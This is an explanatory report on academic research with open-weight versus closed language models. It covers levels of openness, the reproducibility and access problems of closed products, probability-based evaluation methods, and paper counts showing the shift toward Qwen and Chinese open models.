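# Academic study of openly released AI models and how its findings spread

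## Open weights, closed models and what outsiders can examine

A language model is a computer program that calculates which piece of text is likely to follow the text it is given. ChatGPT, Claude and similar products run on such models. Some developers let anyone download their models, while others keep the model on their own computers and sell access to it. University researchers do much of their work on downloadable models. They run a model, inspect the calculations inside it, retrain it and publish the problems they find. But many of the most widely used products run on models that outsiders can't inspect, so it matters how far findings from downloadable models also apply to those.

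### What a model consists of

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given "The capital of France is", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 0.9 to "Paris" and far less to each of the others. The program builds a reply by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation.

The probabilities come from a neural network, which is made of many layers of simple units. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a number of its own, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. Those multipliers are the model's weights, which are learned in training rather than written by hand. The network predicts the next token in a passage from its training data, and the training program computes an error, −log(p), where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. The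 error is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and moves on to the next passage. This first phase, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide.

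Developers state a model's size as its number of weights, also called parameters. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes of disk space. Almost all current language models are transformers, a design in which each layer calculates how much every token should draw on the tokens before it. This calculation is called attention.

Activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes while it processes a text. They change with every input, whereas the weights stay the same from one conversation to the next. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment in training, and researchers can compare a series of checkpoints to see when a behaviour first appeared.

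Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text but makes a poor assistant. Developers turn the base model into an assistant by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of examples) and by related methods that reward answers people prefer. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model again for a purpose the developer never considered.

### What a download allows that a chat window does not

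A researcher can question a model by typing in a chat window, or use a programming interface to have software send ten thousand questions overnight. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a closed model through this interface, within limits. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, group all question-and-answer work under "prompting". Prompting works on any model, and some researchers prefer closed models for it because the strongest models tend to be closed and researchers don't need their own hardware to use them.

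With the weights on her own machine, a researcher can study the sentence about France in more detail. She can read the exact probability of every possible next token. She can also record the activations in the twentieth layer and look for a pattern that appears whenever the text concerns France. Then she can run the model on "The capital of Italy is", copy the activations from that run into the same place in the run on the France sentence, and see whether the answer changes to "Rome". If it does, the copied activations help cause the answer, which is a stronger result than finding that they correlate with it. Researchers use such interventions to establish a mechanism, the internal computation that produces a behaviour.

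A researcher who downloads a model's weights can also change the model permanently. Miller and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology gathered more than 250 papers and listed what researchers did with downloaded weights. They fine-tuned models, examined their internal workings, continued pre-training on new text, compressed models to make them cheaper to run, combined several models into one, altered their components and measured how well different chips ran them. Closed interfaces allow restricted fine-tuning and a little inspection, but none of the other uses.

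Downloaded weights also do not change. When a company retires an old version of a closed model, nobody can repeat the experiments that used it, as Miller and colleagues point out. An outsider who tests a commercial product is often testing more than a model. Bengio and colleagues describe ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with web access and content processing. If such a product refuses a request, an outsider may be unable to tell whether the refusal came from the model's training or from a separate filter.

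Examining open models costs money. Most of the models that Miller and colleagues looked at have between 7 and 70 billion weights and run on one graphics processor or a small cluster, which a university department can afford. The largest open models of 2026 need far more hardware.

### From closed to fully open

Developers differ in how much of their models they release. The leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closed, as The Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* noted in August 2026. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by a researcher who helped build one of the fully open families, gives the clearest examples of the more open kinds.

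| Degree of openness | What outsiders get | Current example |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Answers through a website, app or programming interface, sometimes with limited fine-tuning | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) |
| Open-weight | The weights, the architecture and the code to run the model | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) |
| Open-weight with partial data | The same, plus much of the training data | Nemotron (Nvidia) |
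| Fully open | The weights, the training data and the training code, usually with checkpoints | Apertus 1.5 (a Swiss public consortium) |

Bengio and colleagues grade openness on a finer scale. They place models that outsiders cannot use at all at the closed end, and they rank an interface that allows fine-tuning as more open than one that only lets users query the model.

The Swiss release shows what full openness involves. Its technical report, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), lists the finished models, the major intermediate checkpoints, the training and evaluation code, and every dataset the developers used, with versions and licences. Users must still accept a usage policy before downloading the model. Instella-MoE, a smaller model trained on AMD chips, is comparably open. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) promises checkpoints from every major stage of training, from the initial training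 on raw text to the final round of reward-based training.

Such releases are the exception, since most developers who advertise an "open" model publish the weights but withhold the training data. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the public documentation of 41 releases against 24 disclosure criteria. Of the 27 open-weight entries, 23 disclosed how much data went into the model, but only five adequately described how the developer had acquired it, and none gave enough information to reproduce the dataset or offered the training code. All 14 fully open entries did both. This contrast results partly from the study's method, because Islam and Zaman grouped the releases by whether such materials were available. Their absence from all 27 open-weight entries is still informative, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) similarly reports that none of sixteen notable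 open releases came with the account of its data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

Developers do not reliably disclose more over time. Meta named the data sources for the first LLaMA model and the share that each contributed. Islam and Zaman found no equivalent breakdown in its reports on later versions. The Llama 3.1 report does, however, describe how the data was processed in more detail than the Llama 2 report.

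Missing training data limits research on open-weight models, which is easy to overlook because everything else about the model seems to be available. If a model does well on a mathematics test, it may have learned mathematics, or its training data may have included the test questions and their answers, a problem known as contamination. Researchers can seldom tell which from the weights alone, but if they have the training data, they can search it for the questions.

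The label "open source" can cause some confusion because journalists and companies often apply it to any model with downloadable weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, requires more, and people still disagree about which components a model must include to qualify. Licences also differ, and some contain commercial terms that rarely affect universities. DeepSeek uses the permissive MIT licence, while Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, according to Lambert, requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to the model and pass a revenue threshold of $20 million.

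### From BERT to Kimi K3

Early language models were freely available. OpenAI published the weights of its first GPT model in June 2018. That October, Google published those of BERT, which fills in missing words rather than continuing a text as GPT does. BERT ran on modest hardware, and researchers studied its inner workings so thoroughly that the work became known as BERTology.

OpenAI broke with the custom in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 but withheld the full version. The company gave several reasons, including fears of spam and offensive output, according to *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026), a survey by the industry analyst firm RedMonk. OpenAI released the full version nine months later, and GPT-2 became a standard object of study. In 2020, it kept GPT-3's weights private and offered the model only through an interface, so outsiders could query the most capable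 language model of its day but not examine its internal workings.

Two releases in 2022 gave researchers larger models to examine. Meta published OPT in May, together with the logbook of its training run, and a large volunteer collaboration released BLOOM in July with its data and code. On 24 February 2023, Meta released LLaMA's weights and the code to run them, but its terms ruled out commercial use, so the Open Source Initiative objected to the "open source" label, as PBS's *What's the difference between closed, open-source and open-weight AI?* recounts. Researchers adopted LLaMA and its successors anyway. In April 2023 the non-profit group EleutherAI released Pythia, a set of models built for research that share a design and differ in size. EleutherAI also published their training data and checkpoints from the whole course of training. Pythia didn't rival the commercial chatbots, but it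 was valuable because researchers could use it to study how a behaviour changes as a model grows, or when in training it arises.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons by writing out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had announced its first reasoning model, o1, only four months earlier, and R1 performed comparably on several tests. Other Chinese firms followed. By the end of that year Alibaba's Qwen had replaced Llama as the leading open family, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models under the name gpt-oss, its first since GPT-2.

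The open models of 2026 are much larger, and most of the biggest come from China. Zhipu released GLM-5, which has 744 billion weights, in February. According to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, it was trained without Nvidia chips. Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July with 2.8 trillion weights, and the largest version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion. RedMonk considers K3 too big to be practical on local hardware. Meta launched its Muse Spark model as a closed product in April. In October it released an open-weight version with 816 billion weights, as The Standard reported in *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*.

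OpenAI and Meta have both moved from open to closed and back, for reasons that had little to do with what researchers needed. Academics know best the models that companies happened to release at a convenient size, so a finding about "language models" may rest on only one or two model families.

### Three senses in which a finding can spread

A finding about an open model can reach other systems in three ways. First, another model may behave the same way in the same circumstances. Second, the same kind of internal computation may produce the behaviour in both models. Third, people who build or run other systems may adopt something from the research, such as a way of measuring or fixing a fault.

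The same behaviour can have different causes, and a weakness can be present without producing a visible fault. For example, a van will not start on freezing mornings. A mechanic fits a new battery, the van starts, and she concludes that the cold had drained the old, worn-out one. A neighbour's van also fails to start in the frost, but a new battery does not help because the diesel has thickened in its fuel line. A third van has a battery as worn as the first van's and would fail in the same way after one night outdoors, but it starts every time because it spends its nights in a heated garage.

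Whether a company adopts a remedy doesn't depend only on whether it has the problem. A taxi firm hears about the trouble and replaces all its batteries each autumn, although none of its cars has ever failed to start. The manufacturer of the first van, meanwhile, may know exactly what is wrong and change nothing, because better batteries cost money.

The same behaviour can recur in several models because the models are related. Developers draw on much the same web pages for training data, and some train a new model on the answers of an older one, a practice known as distillation. Google distils its open-weight Gemma models from its closed Gemini models, and Meta made the small Muse Glimmer from Muse Spark in the same way, as RedMonk notes. If a quirk appears in both Gemma and Gemini, it may have spread through distillation, so the match is weak evidence that an unrelated model would share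 it.

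## What each level of access allows a researcher to conclude

How well an experiment supports a finding depends on what the researcher could see, and it helps to know this before asking whether the finding applies to other models. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) sets out which scientific claims a closed model can support. In the paper, a closed model means the whole product, including any software around the language model. The paper focuses on claims that reach beyond the test itself, such as "This model can't do long division", which implies that the model will fail again tomorrow.

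Such a claim assumes that tomorrow's model will be the same as today's, that the failure comes from the language model rather than from other software in the product, and that the output contains the information the question calls for. Michaelov and colleagues argue that closed products undermine all three assumptions, and they call the resulting problems versioning, credit assignment and information restriction.

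### The versioning problem

Companies change their products without changing the names. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI altered the style of GPT-5.5 Instant's answers in ChatGPT and the programming interface, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. A researcher who measured the length of its answers in early May and again in June would have measured two systems under one name. OpenAI announced this change, but Michaelov and colleagues note that it has not always announced such changes.

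*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) provides the best-known evidence of such changes. The researchers compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by asking each whether 500 numbers, such as 17077, were prime, and telling it to reason step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. GPT-4's average reply shrank from 821 characters to about four, because the June version answered without the reasoning. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had got worse.

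Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. A program that always answers "yes" would therefore score 100% and one that always answers "no" would score zero, although neither can tell a prime from a composite number (one with divisors other than 1 and itself). They tested the same versions on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes, and excluded any with a factor below 30 so that the last digit wouldn't reveal the answer.

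The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered that a number was prime, and the June version almost always answered that it was composite. GPT-3.5 switched the other way. Even the versions that wrote out their reasoning usually listed the divisors to try, then answered that none worked, without doing the divisions. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were equally bad at the task.

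A model's capabilities come from pre-training and should stay largely the same, while companies regularly adjust its behaviour by fine-tuning. A test that contained only primes could not show whether a model had lost the ability to identify them or had only become more likely to answer "no". Zou, who co-wrote the study that used this test, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to tell in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

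The objection refutes the popular reading of the study, but versioning is still a problem because the same questions did get opposite answers three months apart. Michaelov and colleagues, who cite the study's 2024 journal version, put the variation at up to 60%, well below the 95 percentage points in the first version. Narayanan and Kapoor could make their correction by running composite numbers only because OpenAI still offered both versions of each model. Both versions of GPT-3.5 have since become unavailable, so nobody can try a third set of numbers on them.

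The versioning problem threatens every claim about how a closed model behaves, why it behaves that way or how it compares with another model. A company could reduce the problem by letting users name an exact version, keeping old versions available for a reasonable period and giving credible assurances that nothing in them had changed. Michaelov and colleagues know of no company that does all this. OpenAI offers dated versions but later closes them. *Deprecation notice*, a forum post that reproduces an email from the company, gives 23 July 2026 as the closing date for a GPT-4o search model dated 11 March 2025. That leaves about sixteen months, at most, in which anyone could repeat work done with the model.

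Downloaded weights solve the problem, but Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to record the download date and keep a copy, since a developer can replace or withdraw its weights. Researchers should also report their hardware and software, which can affect the results.

### The credit assignment problem

Besides filters and web access, a commercial product usually has a system prompt, a set of instructions the company places before the user's message. It may also keep a memory of earlier conversations and generate reasoning that the user never sees. Other software picks each token using the probabilities the model computes. An outsider sees only the combined result. If one product has a calculator and another does not, a researcher can learn little from their arithmetic scores about which language model is better at arithmetic.

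Chen and colleagues sent GPT-4 a hundred questions that it was not supposed to answer. The share it answered directly fell from 21% in March to 5% in June, and they suggested that OpenAI had probably added a stronger safety layer. But further fine-tuning could have produced the same figures, and they could not tell which had happened from the model's answers alone.

This problem affects any claim about the language model inside a product, especially comparisons and explanations. A company could solve it by offering the model without the surrounding software, as OpenAI did with the original GPT-3, or by letting researchers control the other components. Anyone with the weights can run the model alone, then add a filter or a search tool and measure the difference it makes.

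### The information restriction problem

Even a stable product with nothing added returns only text, which leaves out most of what the model computed. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a doctor who wants to know how much probability the model assigned to its leading diagnosis and to the alternatives. She could ask the model for percentages, but the numbers it writes may not match the probabilities it computed.

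Grammar shows the difference in more detail. Suppose a researcher wants to find out whether a model has learned that "every child" takes a singular verb. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, used the pair "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Both sentences start with "Every child", so that part cancels out and only the last two words matter. With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

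| Sentence | Probability of the verb | Probability of "studied" after it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every child has studied | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.0001 |
| Every child have studied | 0.0005 | 0.002 | 0.000001 |

The correct sentence is a hundred times as probable as the incorrect one, a difference of about 4.6 in log probability. The researcher repeats the comparison for hundreds of pairs and counts how often the correct sentence is more probable.

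She compares sentences only within a pair because probability also depends on what a sentence is about. A correct sentence about an odd subject can be less probable than a faulty one about an everyday subject. Some critics have argued that if probability reflected grammar, a single cut-off would separate all correct sentences from all faulty ones. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) responds with a formal account that treats a sentence's probability as the result of both its message and its grammaticality. Since the two sentences in a pair carry nearly the same message, the difference in their probabilities mostly reflects grammar.

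A chat window doesn't show these probabilities. Even if it let the researcher sample continuations of "Every child" freely, the word "have", at 0.0005, would turn up only about once in 2,000 attempts. So she asks the model which sentence is better English, then asks again with the order reversed. To answer correctly, the model has to handle the question as well as the grammar. Hu and Levy tried both methods on three open models and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models, and comparing probabilities nearly always gave the better score. A wrong answer therefore doesn't show that the model has failed to learn the rule. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found that the extra demands of such questions hide the abilities of smaller models more than those of larger ones.

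The results are less clear for newer and larger models. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested 21 open models. Those with fewer than 70 billion weights did better when the researchers compared probabilities, while those with 70 billion or more did better when asked. The two methods also often disagreed about individual pairs, with agreement of about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

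Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, found a wider gap between prompted answers and probability scores when he tested sentences that mark the stressed word with capitals or bold type. For example, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a suitable answer to "Who did Phil give a book to?", but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is not. All 17 models he tested beat chance when he compared the probabilities they gave the sentences. When asked to choose between the sentences, the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 reached 95.3%, well above its score by probability.

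Pasternak argues that models rarely produce unrequested capitals or bold type, so both sentences are improbable for reasons unrelated to where the stress falls. He tested this by replacing the usual markers with random strings of punctuation, which models are even less likely to produce. Accuracy fell less when he asked models to choose than when he compared probabilities, as his explanation predicts.

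Michaelov and colleagues call comparing probabilities, rather than asking a model questions, the most reliable way to test whether it can generate grammatical text. That claim now looks too strong for some larger models, although Pasternak suggests that the two methods measure different things, roughly comprehension and production. Their argument for access to probabilities is stronger. Song and colleagues and Pasternak needed that access even to score the answers to their questions, because they compared the probabilities of possible replies such as "A" and "B". Without being able to use both methods, they could not have discovered that the results disagreed. Michaelov and colleagues also warn that asking questions favours large, heavily fine-tuned models, so comparisons based on questions may make closed models look better than they are.

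Access to activations lets a researcher test whether a model represents grammaticality separately from probability. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) describes such a test, which uses simple classifiers to predict from a model's activations whether a sentence is grammatical. To keep the classifiers from relying on probability, the researchers trained some of them on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. This requires both activations and sentence probabilities from the same model.

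Companies could let researchers see a model's activations and the probability of any token they choose without publishing any weights. OpenAI used to provide these probabilities, but it removed the feature from one GPT-3.5 model two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper. Michaelov and colleagues know of no current closed model that offers either.

### Which claims a closed model can support

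Michaelov and colleagues sort research by its goal and ask what each goal requires. The examples in this version of their table are illustrative.

| Goal | Example | Is a closed model enough? | Are open weights enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence proof | Showing that a model has invented a legal case at least once | Yes | Yes |
| Producing a solution that people can check | Finding a proof that a mathematician then verifies | Yes | Yes |
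| Evaluation | Measuring how often a model invents cases | Only if the version stays fixed | Yes |
| Comparison | Showing that one model invents fewer cases than another | Only if the version stays fixed and outsiders can separate the model from the other components | Yes |
| Explanation from behaviour | Showing that a general weakness in recalling names lies behind the invented cases | Only if all three problems are solved | Yes |
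| Explanation from mechanism | Identifying the internal computation that produces an invented case | No | Sometimes, because the answer may also require training data or code |

Existence proofs matter most for the spread of findings. If researchers discover a fault in an open model, a single recorded failure in a closed product shows that the product can fail in the same way. To say how often it fails, they need a version of the product that stays fixed. They can't establish from the text it produces whether it fails for the same internal reason.

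The table overstates how well open weights let a researcher explain a model from its behaviour. The checklist at the end of the same paper calls for information about the model's design, including its training data, before researchers explain why it behaves as it does. Otherwise they might miss a difference in the data that is the real cause.

### What the weights leave out

If OpenAI published the weights of both 2023 versions of GPT-4, a researcher could read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" when each version is asked whether a number is prime, find the activations that tip the June version towards "no", and perhaps reverse the change. She would still not know why the answers had changed. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that one version may have seen more questions about primes during fine-tuning and the other more about composites. She would need the fine-tuning data to check this. To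 show that the imbalance caused the change, she would have to retrain the model on a balanced set, which requires the training code and a checkpoint from before the fine-tuning. Later checkpoints would show when in training the answers shifted.

Much of the work Miller and colleagues listed needs only a model's weights. But a researcher who doesn't know what data a model was originally trained on can be misled even when she trains it further herself, as happened when random rewards raised one model family's mathematics scores.

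A researcher needs more than one copy of a model to answer some questions. Song and colleagues tested whether models can introspect, meaning report on their own internal probabilities. They asked a model which sentence in each pair was better and checked how closely its answers followed the probabilities it gave the sentences. A close match would not be enough to show introspection, because two models that learned similar grammar from similar text would also match each other. So they also compared the answers with the probabilities of other models, including near-identical ones.

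The closest comparison used OLMo 2, a fully open model family from the Allen Institute for AI that includes copies differing only in their random seed, the number that sets the weights' starting values. The models' answers matched the probabilities of these copies about as closely as their own. Only the match with unrelated models differed significantly. If Song and colleagues had compared each model only with unrelated ones, they might have mistaken ordinary similarity for introspection. Pasternak cautions that their conclusion rests on failing to find an effect, which is weaker evidence than finding one.

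This control required repeated training runs rather than training data, so a developer could publish the resulting models while keeping its data private. Michaelov and colleagues also recommend repeated runs, and cite a study of fifty pre-training runs that builds on Pythia.

### Closed interfaces with more access, and products as objects of study

A few closed interfaces return the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, along with a short list of alternatives. If the list after "Every child" includes "has" but not "have", the researcher knows that "has" was more probable. With rarer constructions, both words may be missing. Michaelov and colleagues add that companies do not explain how they calculate these probabilities, which can vary between identical requests. Companies could also give selected researchers deeper access.

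Fine-tuning through an interface is useful too. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) used 56,283 conversations to fine-tune a version of GPT-4o to predict how far a conversation would change a person's mind. If a researcher tests the original and a fine-tuned copy of the same version in the same week, most hidden components affect both equally, so the difference between them is reasonable evidence of what the fine-tuning did. This supports a stronger claim than an existence proof, although she still can't see what changed inside the model. The paper also examined whether larger models persuade better, but the companies had not published the sizes of their closed models, so it used estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation.

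The commercial product may also be the right thing to study in research on persuasion. Hundreds of millions of people use such products, with their filters and hidden instructions, and a bare model in a laboratory may affect people differently. Michaelov and colleagues accept that research on how AI affects people should generally use the systems people actually use, and that even a single harmful output can matter. A researcher making a claim about the whole product does not need to know which component produced the behaviour.

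The versioning problem remains. The persuasion researchers gave a date for the GPT-4o version they tested, so readers at least know which system the result describes. They also tested GPT-4.5, whose retirement OpenAI announced in May 2026.

A change in behaviour can do as much damage as a loss of ability to people who build software on these products. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 fifty programming problems and submitted its unedited answers to an automatic checker, which accepted 52% of the March version's answers and 10% of the June version's. They attributed the drop mainly to formatting marks that the June version had started to put around its code. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that Chen's team hadn't checked whether the code was correct without the marks. The code may have been just as good as before, but a program that ran GPT-4's answers automatically would have stopped working.

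## What counts of published papers show

Several teams have counted published papers by the models they use or the work they cite. In the largest of these counts, nearly half of the papers from January through June 2026 used Alibaba's Qwen family of models.

### Eight uses of a model

Miller and colleagues built their list of uses from papers about eight families of open models: GPT-2, Llama 2, Llama 3, Falcon, Mistral, Phi-3 and two generations of Qwen. They searched a database of more than 260 million scholarly articles for papers that named one of these families in the title or abstract. For each family they took the hundred most cited papers, or all of them if there were fewer, for a total of 557, including some duplicates. They discarded papers that only mentioned a model or only prompted it. In the rest, they counted a use only if they found a passage proving that the researchers had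 needed the weights. That left 258 papers, published between 2019 and 2024.

| Use | Share of the 258 papers | Sample study |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% | Researchers at Ohio State University trained several open models on chemistry data, and one then beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on many chemistry tasks. |
| Examination of weights or activations | 27% | A team worked out how one type of layer in a transformer contributes to the prediction of the next word. |
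| Compression | 27% | Nvidia researchers shrank a Mistral model from 12 billion weights to 8 billion, and it outperformed other models of its new size on common tests. |
| Modification of components | 16% | Researchers in Singapore found layers that matter for safety and edited them, so that the model resisted attempts to talk it out of its restrictions. |
| Continued pre-training | 8% | A team trained GPT-2 further on a large body of Spanish text. |
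| Combination of models | 8% | Researchers at Cairo University joined a model that reads chest X-rays to a language model that writes up the findings. |
| Hardware benchmarking | 1% | A team ran a compressed version of Llama 3 on a laptop and a phone to see whether it worked efficiently. |
| Prompting | Not counted | Researchers tested whether code written by 26 open and closed models worked correctly. |

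The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers did several of these things.

Miller and colleagues then repeated the exercise with papers that named GPT-4 or Claude 3, both closed models. They found 129 papers that used these models, all by prompting and none by fine-tuning. Since OpenAI does sell fine-tuning, the team searched for examples and found eight papers, all on GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which brought the total to 137. These eight are evidence that such work exists, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is because the team searched for them specifically.

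OpenAI's restrictions help explain why there were so few. A customer could upload at most 512 megabytes of training data, down from a gigabyte when the project began, and could adjust only a handful of settings. Most of the papers that fine-tuned or examined open models could not have used this service, because they either needed more data or tested a training method that OpenAI did not offer.

Some researchers fine-tuned a closed model and an open one in the same study, which gives direct evidence that a finding can recur across models. One team trained GPT-3 and the first LLaMA on invented statements of the form "A is B" and found that neither model could then infer that B is A. The training set had only 3,600 examples, well within OpenAI's limit. The experiment showed that both models failed in this way, but not that the failure had the same internal cause.

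The 258 papers that needed a model's weights make up 46% of the 557, but their share of the papers that used an open model is unknown. The 299 discarded papers include some that prompted an open model and others that never used one, and Miller and colleagues don't report how many there were of each. If 200 of them had only mentioned a model, 72% of the papers that used one would have needed its weights. If only 50 had, 51% would have. The result also depends heavily on which model families are chosen, because 66 of the hundred Mistral papers needed weights and only 12 of the hundred Falcon papers did.

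The sample also excluded fully open models. Miller and colleagues picked eight families that were popular and did well on tests, and none of their developers had published the training data. Researchers who study how training data shapes a model tend to use less popular families such as OLMo, so the sample provides almost no information about their work.

### Separating use from mention

Measuring the share of research that uses open models requires starting from all papers that use any model. Xu, Ding and Bu (2025) made an early attempt in *Position*, a paper about language models in healthcare. They found 6,198 papers on the preprint server arXiv, up to June 2024, that named a particular model in the title or abstract. Of these, 2,982 named only closed models, 2,283 only open ones and 933 both. These counts measure attention rather than use, because an abstract may name GPT-4 only to say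 that a new method beats it. They also miss every paper that uses a model without naming it in the title or abstract.

Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched the full text of 21.3 million papers for 159 model names, grouped into 98 families, and found at least one name in 339,787 papers. Many of these matches did not refer to models, because "Solar" nearly always means the sun, and "Gemini" and "Falcon" also have other meanings. A paper that does refer to a model may only be describing someone else's experiment.

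Dunivin therefore trained three classifiers to read the passage around each name. The first checks whether an ambiguous name refers to the language model, and the second checks whether the paper's authors used the model. The third identifies disclosures that authors used a chatbot to polish their prose or find literature. After these steps, 167,451 papers remained, of which 157,446 appeared between January 2023 and June 2026.

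To train the second classifier, which matters most here, Dunivin coded 150 passages by hand and wrote instructions for a DeepSeek model to do the same. DeepSeek's labels matched the hand coding about 92% of the time. DeepSeek then labelled 1,500 passages, which Dunivin used to train SciBERT, a version of BERT made for scientific text that is small enough to run on millions of passages. Dunivin blanked out the names of the AI models mentioned in the training passages so that SciBERT couldn't simply learn that papers mentioning GPT usually use it.

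SciBERT matched DeepSeek's labels on 89% of passages outside its training data, with an F1 score of 0.93. (F1 combines the share of SciBERT's "use" predictions that were right with the share of true uses that it found; a perfect score is 1.) The classifier that identifies model names had an accuracy of 92% and an F1 of 0.94, and the one that detects disclosure statements had an accuracy of 98% and an F1 of 0.96.

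The 89% should be compared with the 74% that a program would have scored by always answering "use", since DeepSeek had labelled 1,110 of the 1,500 passages as uses. SciBERT also learned from DeepSeek's labels, including the wrong ones. Dunivin counts a family as used if even one passage in the paper passes the tests, so a paper that discusses Qwen ten times without using it can be miscounted if the classifier gets just one of those passages wrong. The broad trends are too large for such errors to explain, but differences of a point or two between families may not be meaningful.

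### How research came to concentrate on Qwen

Dunivin divides the papers into those that use one model family and those that use several. Papers that use one family are more likely to apply a model to a practical or scientific question, while papers that use several are more likely to compare them. This table gives the shares for January to June 2026.

| Family | Access | Share of single-family papers | Share of multi-family papers |
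|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI) | Closed | 44.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Mostly open-weight | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama (Meta) | Open-weight | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| Gemini (Google) | Closed | 6.2% | 32.9% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Closed | 4.0% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek | Open-weight | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Gemma (Google) | Open-weight | 1.9% | 14.6% |
| Mistral | Open-weight | 0.8% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Open-weight | 0.7% | 6.4% |
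| Any open-weight family | | 44.0% | 87.2% |

Taking both groups together, about 72% of the 2026 papers used at least one open-weight family, and about 48% used Qwen.

Qwen's lead is recent. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that Llama was the most used family in its sample of papers about large general-purpose models. In Dunivin's data, Llama's share of multi-family papers fell from 58.7% in 2024 to 41.3% in 2026, and its share of single-family papers peaked at 12.0% in 2025. Mistral, the only major European family, also declined. Published papers lag behind model releases, so families released in late 2025 and 2026 will probably gain share.

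These figures don't show what share of research needs model weights. Dunivin counts a paper as using Qwen whether its authors retrained the model or typed questions into Alibaba's website. Miller and colleagues can distinguish these uses but excluded papers of the second kind. Nobody has combined the two methods by taking a random sample of the papers Dunivin counted and reading each one to see what its authors did.

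Multi-family papers rose from 45% of the total in 2023 to 64% in 2026. This should make it easier to tell whether a behaviour recurs across families, because a team that tests several can see at once whether it appears in all of them. But a paper also counts as multi-family if its authors fine-tuned Llama and had GPT-4 grade the answers, even though it provides evidence only about Llama.

The concentration on Qwen matters for the same reason, and some training results have turned out to depend on that family.

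### Who chooses open weights, and why

Dunivin also asked whether researchers in China choose open models more often than others do. The analysis used only single-family papers, since a team that picks one family reveals more about its preferences than a team that tests ten. It covered 48,129 papers for which the country of the first or last author was known. Leaving out one term, for authors with Chinese names who work elsewhere, the model is

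log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × C + f(t) + u

Here p is the probability that the paper's model family is open-weight, and C is 1 if the first or last author works at a Chinese institution and 0 otherwise. The term f(t) allows for open models becoming more popular everywhere over time, and u adjusts for the research subfield. Moving C from 0 to 1 multiplies the odds, p / (1 − p), by e^b. Dunivin estimates this odds ratio at 2.23 (95% confidence interval 2.12 to 2.34).

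An odds ratio of 2.23 means that the odds of choosing an open model are 2.23 times as high for Chinese researchers, not that they are 2.23 times as likely to choose one. Suppose that 30% of papers from elsewhere, in a given subfield and month, use an open model. The odds are 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 2.23 gives odds of 0.96, or a probability of 49%, which is about 1.6 times as high as 30%.

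The choice of subfield accounts for some of the raw gap. Dunivin's ratio fell from 2.87 to 2.13 after adjusting for subfield, because Chinese researchers publish more in areas where everyone favours open models. It rose slightly to 2.23 when Dunivin excluded authors outside China with Chinese names from the comparison group.

Dunivin argues that the growth of open-weight models is not a sign that scientists have come to value openness. The main evidence is a second regression that separates Chinese open models from all others. In 2026, papers from Chinese institutions had a 37.1% adjusted probability of using a Chinese open-weight family, against 9.2% for papers with no visible link to China. For open-weight families from other countries, the probabilities were 15.0% and 18.5%, respectively. If Chinese researchers chose open models because they valued openness, they should also use Llama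 and Mistral more often than other researchers do, but the regression does not show this.

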